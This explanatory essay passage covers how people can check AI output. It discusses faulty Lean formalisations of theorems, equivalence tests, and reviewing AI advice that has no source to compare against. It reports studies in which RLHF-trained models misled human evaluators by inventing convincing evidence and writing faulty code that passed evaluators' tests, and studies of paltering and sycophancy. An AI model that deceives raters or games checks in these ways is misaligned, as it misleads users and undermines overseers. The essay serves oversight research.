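| Uses whole numbers instead of real numbers | Mistranslation | Yes, but it says nothing about fractions. |
| Adds the condition *a* = 0 | Addition | Yes, because no number can meet both conditions. |

A proof therefore rules out the version with the missing condition, but not the other two. The last version is useless because Lean would accept a proof of it even if its conclusion were "1 = 2".

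If an AI system disproves a statement instead, the danger is that the formal version leaves out a condition. If the algebra rule were an unsolved problem, a system could quickly and correctly refute the version without *a* ≠ 0, but the problem itself would still be open. Readers should look for missing conditions in a computer-checked disproof, and for extra conditions and a weakened conclusion in a computer-checked proof.

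*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions two such mistakes. The formal version of Erdős Problem 56 was missing a condition, and that of Problem 480 required *m* ≠ 0 where it should have required *n* ≠ 0. AI systems found these errors, which suggests that trying to prove or disprove a statement is a useful way to test it. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts examined a sample of AI-generated statements that AI provers had failed to prove. The experts could not prove 22 percent of them either, mostly because a condition was missing.

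The source can also be wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some maths problems in a popular test set, as stated in ordinary language, lacked conditions needed for a proof. A faithful formal version would omit the same conditions, just as a faithful translation repeats a false claim.

### Translating a formal statement back into ordinary language

A mathematician who doesn't read Lean can use back-translation. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language without seeing the textbook. A second model compares the result with the textbook by answering two questions:

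- Does the textbook statement follow from the back-translation?
- Does the back-translation follow from the textbook statement?

If both answers are yes, the formal version gets the top score of 3. If only the first is yes, the formal version is stronger than the textbook version and gets a 2, which counts as acceptable. If the first answer is no, it normally gets a 1.

The version of the algebra rule without *a* ≠ 0 would score 2. It would imply the correct rule if it were true, but it is false. Accepting stronger versions is reasonable only if someone has also proved them in Lean. For an unproved statement, a score of 2 should prompt a check for a missing condition.

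Back-translation can also hide a missing condition completely. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well AI systems translate university mathematics into Lean, gives an example. The textbook says, in short, that if a non-empty set of square matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. "Closed" means that multiplying or inverting matrices in the set never produces one outside it. An AI system translated the textbook statement almost word for word.

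The trouble is the word "inverse". A matrix of zeros has no inverse in ordinary mathematics, but Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines its inverse as the zero matrix so that every matrix has one. Now take the set that contains only the zero matrix:

1. The set is not empty.
2. Zero times zero is zero, so the set is closed under products.
3. In Mathlib, the inverse of zero is zero, so the set is closed under inverses.
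4. The set does not contain the identity matrix.

The formal statement is therefore false. It needed to say that every matrix in the set has a true inverse, which the textbook took for granted. But a back-translator would naturally write "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook exactly. A reader comparing the two would miss the error behind "inverse", just as a reader would miss the German *depressiv* behind "depressed".

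Direct comparison did not settle whether this translation was correct either. Three human reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10, and two AI judges scored it 10 and 6. To see the error, a reviewer has to know both Mathlib's definition of an inverse and what the theorem means.

### Testing whether two formal statements are equivalent

If a trusted formal version of the theorem already exists, software can compare a new version with it. In the usual test, as *ITPEval* (2026) describes it, the software tries to prove each version from the other. The new version passes if both attempts succeed.

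This test would catch the algebra rule without *a* ≠ 0, because nobody can derive a false statement from a true one. But it may accept the version that covers only whole numbers. The prover is supposed to derive the real-number rule from the whole-number rule, but it can ignore the whole-number rule and prove the real-number rule directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two proved theorems pass an unrestricted test for this reason, even "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". A more powerful prover makes the problem worse, because it can prove more statements directly.

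Earlier tests therefore limit the methods a prover may use. SemantEq instead requires a chain of small, permitted steps from each statement to the other. A step can rearrange the logic, rewrite part of the statement with an equation or equivalence from the library, change a variable, or weaken the statement in a simple way, such as dropping part of it. The software then checks that the finished proof used the other statement.

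Li and colleagues compared SemantEq with an earlier test, BEq+, on 1,303 pairs of statements. In the table, a non-equivalent pair counts as an error the test should catch.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SemantEq | 934 of 934 (100%) | 127 of 369 (34%) |
| BEq+ | 924 of 934 (98.9%) | 141 of 369 (38%) |

Both tests caught almost every wrong statement in this set but rejected about a third of the correct ones. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq accepted none. When a language model wrote the proofs and could use any method, it "proved" about two in five non-equivalent pairs equivalent under two of the four prompts. Checking its proofs against SemantEq's rules removed all of these false matches and still confirmed 81 percent of the equivalent pairs.

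The software may reject a correct statement because it found no acceptable proof, so a person should look at rejected statements before discarding them. A pass means that the new version agrees with the trusted one, but both may contain the same mistake, so someone still has to compare the trusted version with the original theorem.

### How often AI systems misstate a theorem

Zhang and colleagues had AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. They first checked whether each translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as properly written. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the translation with the textbook. It passed if both judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest systems. "Known errors" are rejected translations that a further review found to be wrong.

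| System | Compiled | Passed | Known errors | Known errors as a share of compiled statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 54 | 45 | 7 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 131 | 54 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 214 | 189 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 218 | 189 | 3 | 1.4% |

With tools, GPT-5.2 could search the library, get a draft from another model and correct its work after seeing Lean's error messages. The error messages helped most with getting statements to compile. On their own, they raised the number of statements that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that also passed the judges' check from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the check rose from 9 to 76. Compiling is roughly like fluency in a translation. Correcting a statement until it compiles removes the visible errors but can leave the wrong meaning.

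The two newer models did far better, but their error rates are minimums because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. For the GPT-5.2 system with tools, an expert checked 70 translations that both judges had accepted and found three of them wrong. Three human reviewers identified that system's 54 known errors, while other AI models reviewed the rejected translations from the remaining systems. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of those models, so it helped judge its own work. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same procedure on translations that people had already reviewed, it missed about one error in six. The textbooks are also available online, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

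As the translations improved, the judge's rejections became much less informative. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations from the two newer models, and the review found errors in only four of them. Many of the others were correct but unusual ways of writing the theorem. With any check, false alarms make up a larger share of rejections when real errors are rarer.

Human experts are an imperfect standard too. Three reviewers separately assessed 59 translations from Aristotle, and each pair agreed on between 76 and 91 percent of them. In another set, most of the reviewers accepted two statements that were later confirmed wrong in Lean. One was false because the translation had dropped the condition *a* ≤ *b*. Zhang and colleagues could settle these cases because a false formal statement can be disproved, an advantage that reviewers of translations and clinical notes lack.

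Textbook statements are also easier to check than new research, which often depends on definitions that are not yet in the library. Li and colleagues cite an expert review of one AI system's formal mathematics, which found the system weakest at choosing definitions. Any theorem that uses a wrong definition can look right but mean something other than what was intended, so the reviewer has to read the definitions as well as the theorem.

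*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used AI for this kind of comparison. Like a bilingual reviser, the model had both the source and the output, in this case the original research paper and the Lean file. Its task was to look for errors in the formal version without trying to prove the theorem. A mathematician could use its comments to decide which conditions and definitions to read first, but would still have to read the others.

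## Persuasive AI answers with no source text to compare

Suppose a school charity can afford either a breakfast club or evening tutoring, and asks an AI system which will do more for children's reading. It gets this answer:

"The breakfast club is the better choice. In a 2019 trial in 40 schools, breakfast clubs advanced children's reading by two months. Tutoring costs four times as much per child, so the club will do more for the same money."

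The advice could be wrong even if both factual claims are true. For the price of tutoring one child, the charity could give four children breakfast, for a combined eight months of reading progress. If tutoring advances one child's reading by ten months, it is the better choice. The answer leaves out how well tutoring works, and the charity has no source text to check for the missing figure.

### Where the analogy with translation breaks

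A reviewer can check the English medicine leaflet against the German original, but there is no comparable standard for the charity's answer, because one trustee may care only about reading while another wants hungry children fed whether or not their reading improves. Collecting more opinions may not produce a standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale, and suggests that they may have no real preference about many routine answers.

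The claims about the trial and the costs are true or false regardless of what the trustees want, but checking them is a different job from revising a translation, because an adviser, unlike a translator, is at fault for faithfully repeating a false claim.

A reviser who reads both German and English can check a translation against its source. People who ask an AI system for advice often don't know the answer, so they are in a worse position than a hospital that has its own consent form translated and knows what the translation should say. An education researcher could help a charity check advice about education, but when an AI system proposes new research, even the best expert may not know whether the idea will work.

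Developers also train many AI systems to write answers that people approve of. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People rate answers or choose the better of two.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings.
3. Training adjusts the AI system so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, *d* the raters' detection rate and *f* their false alarm rate, then

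*Approval rate* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose half the answers are correct, and raters catch 60 percent of the wrong ones and reject 20 percent of the right ones. They then approve 60 percent of all answers. If the system learns to write wrong answers so convincingly that raters catch only 35 percent of them, approval rises to 72.5 percent, even though still only half the answers are correct.

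### Does training on ratings make wrong answers harder to reject?

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), some crowdworkers marked the errors in chatbot answers, and others gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

Hosking and colleagues then used hidden instructions to make the chatbots write either cautiously or assertively, and checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the real error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68.

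The instructions changed more than the tone, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. The researchers' marks, the standard for counting errors, are also imperfect. But the crowdworkers' errors went in opposite directions for the two styles, which would be hard to explain if tone made no difference.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training exploits such weaknesses. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators judged the story answers. They had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the story, the model's choice and its argument. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The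 evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Detection rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

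The detection rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. After RLHF, the story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but could pass every test the students wrote.

The evaluators did have a source for the story questions, but it was of limited use because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many to read in three minutes.

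In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll object that the story model had little chance to learn anything but persuasion. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the stories at all.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with general chatbot preferences. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Chandna and colleagues report that the original team defended the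 limited information as realistic for human evaluation.

This is a serious objection to treating the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does not invalidate the human results, because people did approve more wrong answers from these models, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part. They also did not re-run the programming experiment, although they found that its software had cut off about a third of the problems. The experiment is best read as a warning about training a system on approval when neither the system nor the rater can tell what is right. That setup is unusual for reading comprehension, but people who rate open-ended advice often cannot tell which answers are right.

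Later work supports the general concern but doesn't settle how large the effect is. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent. On one set of tests, it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including paltering (using true statements to mislead). The breakfast-club answer would be an example of paltering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which preference data can push a model toward agreeing uncritically with its users.

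People can also prefer a system that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model that argued either for or against it. The models could change average belief substantially in both directions. Participants rated the model more informative and collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and later corrections undid the false persuasion. The researchers told the models which side to take, so the experiment is evidence about what people approve of, not about what RLHF teaches.

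### Checking an answer claim by claim

One substitute for a source is outside evidence. The charity could use it like this:

1. Split the answer into separate claims: the trial took place in 40 schools, breakfast clubs advanced reading by two months, and tutoring costs four times as much.
2. Look for evidence on each claim, starting with the report of the trial.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
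4. Ask whether the conclusion follows from the claims, and what else it would need.

Only the last step reveals that the effect of tutoring is missing. A reviewer who stops at step 3 could find every claim supported and accept bad advice.

Software can do the splitting quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from answers, and only one misstated the answer. But a summary score depends on how the software divides the text. If an answer has one true claim and one false one, its score is 50 percent. If the software splits the false claim into two true details and one false one, the score rises to 75 percent. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns about this. In its example, the splitting step changes a statement about someone's date of birth and makes the answer look more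 accurate than it is, in the same way that back-translators can hide errors.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested how to present evidence to people. Their software split sentences from Gemini's answers into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this material. On 280 sentences for which the software had low confidence, unaided raters were right 69.3 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for raters who saw only the search results and quotations.

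The quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the software's verdict was correct, and did not significantly lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the software's reasoning and verdict reached 86 percent when the software was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The most successful version did not show raters the list of claims, so the gain is stronger evidence for supplying quotations than for splitting an answer into claims.

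The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more accurate when working without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing them the software's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate. The work was also slow. Raters in a follow-up with quotations completed about 15 sentences an hour, so a 30-sentence answer would take one person about two hours.

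*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar danger in explanations. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half of the claims were false. Some crowdworkers saw ten Wikipedia passages, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false. The table covers three of the five groups.

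| What people saw | Right overall | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People spent about a minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages, but they accepted most of ChatGPT's mistakes. Showing them arguments for both sides reduced this problem, but they were no more accurate overall than with the passages. ChatGPT has improved greatly since 2023, so wrong explanations should be less common, but people may also be less prepared for them.

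### Writing down the requirements before reading

A list of requirements is the most direct way to look for something missing. Before reading the AI answer, the trustees could:

1. Write down what a good answer must include, such as the cost of each option per child, its effect on reading, and evidence from similar schools.
2. Agree on how much weight to give to other benefits, such as feeding hungry children.
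3. Look for each item in the answer and treat a gap as a possible error.

The tutoring figure would then be missing from a list the trustees had made themselves. Reviewers of clinical notes can use a list of facts in the same way, but they can take the facts from the consultation, while the trustees have to think of them.

Written criteria often miss errors that their writers did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers to test the criteria for grading them. Criteria that concerned the planted error directly, such as those that mentioned the drug whose dose was wrong, separated the original answer from the faulty one better than general criteria did, but the odds ratio was only 1.32. If general criteria succeeded 50 percent of the time, the directly relevant ones would succeed about 57 percent of the time. The criteria covered some problems, such as a missed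 reason not to give a treatment, better than others, such as a wrong threshold.

People's general impression of an answer may also affect how they judge it on each criterion. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. The raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although neither fault depends on the question. The researchers suspect that first impressions influenced these ratings.

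Neither study measured how many more errors people catch if they write their requirements first. Writing them might take the charity's trustees half an hour. For a research proposal, an expert could be needed to write the list, and might still leave out the most important requirement.

### Answering before seeing the output

A reviewer can also create a second text by answering the question independently:

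1. Write down an answer, the reasons for it and a level of confidence.
2. Read the AI answer and list the disagreements.
3. Look for evidence on each disagreement before changing either answer.

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance. More recent experiments suggest that what happens after the first answer matters a great deal.

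In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

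Everyone answered first, so the experiment compares what people saw afterwards, not the effect of answering first. The debate group also started lower, which left more room for improvement. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not significant. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not improve accuracy.

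*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 106 freelancers estimated the answers to difficult questions, including questions about law and surgery, then saw GPT-4's answer and researched it online. Although they had made their own estimates first, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Giving half of them a list of AI-written research questions made no overall difference. In another experiment, described in a longer account by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, though not overall.

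Noticing an error and acting on it are also separate steps. Experts in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, caught 44 percent of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10 percent of correct AI outputs. They revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21 percent) as when it was right (17 percent).

Answering before seeing the AI's answer can take as much work as doing the whole task, and professionals may dislike it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score brief awakenings in sleep recordings whether they would rather see AI marks from the start or score the recording first. Several wanted the marks from the start. A reviewer is supposed to check whether the AI has marked everything important, but one participant said the work went faster because you could rely on the AI to have done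 so.

### Having a model write critiques

A language model can also look for faults in an answer before a person reviews it:

1. The model receives the question and the answer, quotes doubtful passages and explains what is wrong with each.
2. The reviewer checks each complaint and discards the false ones.
3. The reviewer looks for errors that the model did not mention.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to detect. Reviewers found 27 percent of these flaws without help and 45 percent with the critiques. The summaries' writers considered 73 percent of the unassisted criticisms valid, and 71 percent of the assisted ones. Reviewers took slightly longer with the critiques,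 mainly because they wrote more criticisms.

These reviewers could settle any complaint by checking the original text. The charity has no such text, so a critic's statement that "tutoring is more effective" is another claim it has to check.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticize AI-written code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted in the code than contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than they did. People who used its critiques wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than the model alone.

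McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of supposedly flawless answers to a similar degree. The two figures are not a fair comparison, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic flagged, and reading the critique could have swayed the reviewer. Reviewers also spent time on the other 76 percent of flagged answers, where they did not confirm a substantial problem.

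Newer AI critics still have trouble with missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a researcher who combined all the systems might have to read many mistaken complaints to find the valid ones.

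### Can comparison work without a source?

The argument for applying translators' methods here is that people judge better when they have something to compare. In Si and colleagues' experiment, Wikipedia passages raised accuracy from 59 to 73 percent, and critiques helped reviewers find flaws they would have missed. AI explanations misled fact-checkers more than evidence that came without a verdict, as with the Spanish translations that people considered sharing with a neighbour. On this view, a reviewer needs to compare the answer with a second text piece by piece, as a translation reviser does, and can find or write that text.

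The objection to comparing an AI answer with search results or a critique is that the comparison depends on the quality of that second text. In Robert's experiment, comparing a translation with its source helped professionals correct many more accuracy errors, but the source was complete and the translator had not written it. Evidence from a search is often incomplete. Even for claims that people had written from Wikipedia, the ten retrieved passages in Si and colleagues' study contained all the necessary evidence only 81.5 percent of the time. A critique may come from a model that misses the same errors as the one that wrote the answer.

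Better scores can also hide a failure to catch errors. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone on factual questions. They suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that AI help raised human accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions rather than successfully overruling wrong ones. As AI systems improve, relying on them in this way will produce better answers and less checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

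Researchers can calculate these accuracy figures only because they chose questions with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for a new research proposal or for most personal advice, so the figures are weaker evidence for those tasks than for fact-checking.

The case for comparison is stronger for the factual parts of an answer than for its recommendation. The charity can read the trial report, check the costs and find out how well tutoring works. But even if tutoring is better for reading, the trustees still have to decide how much it matters that some of the children come to school hungry.
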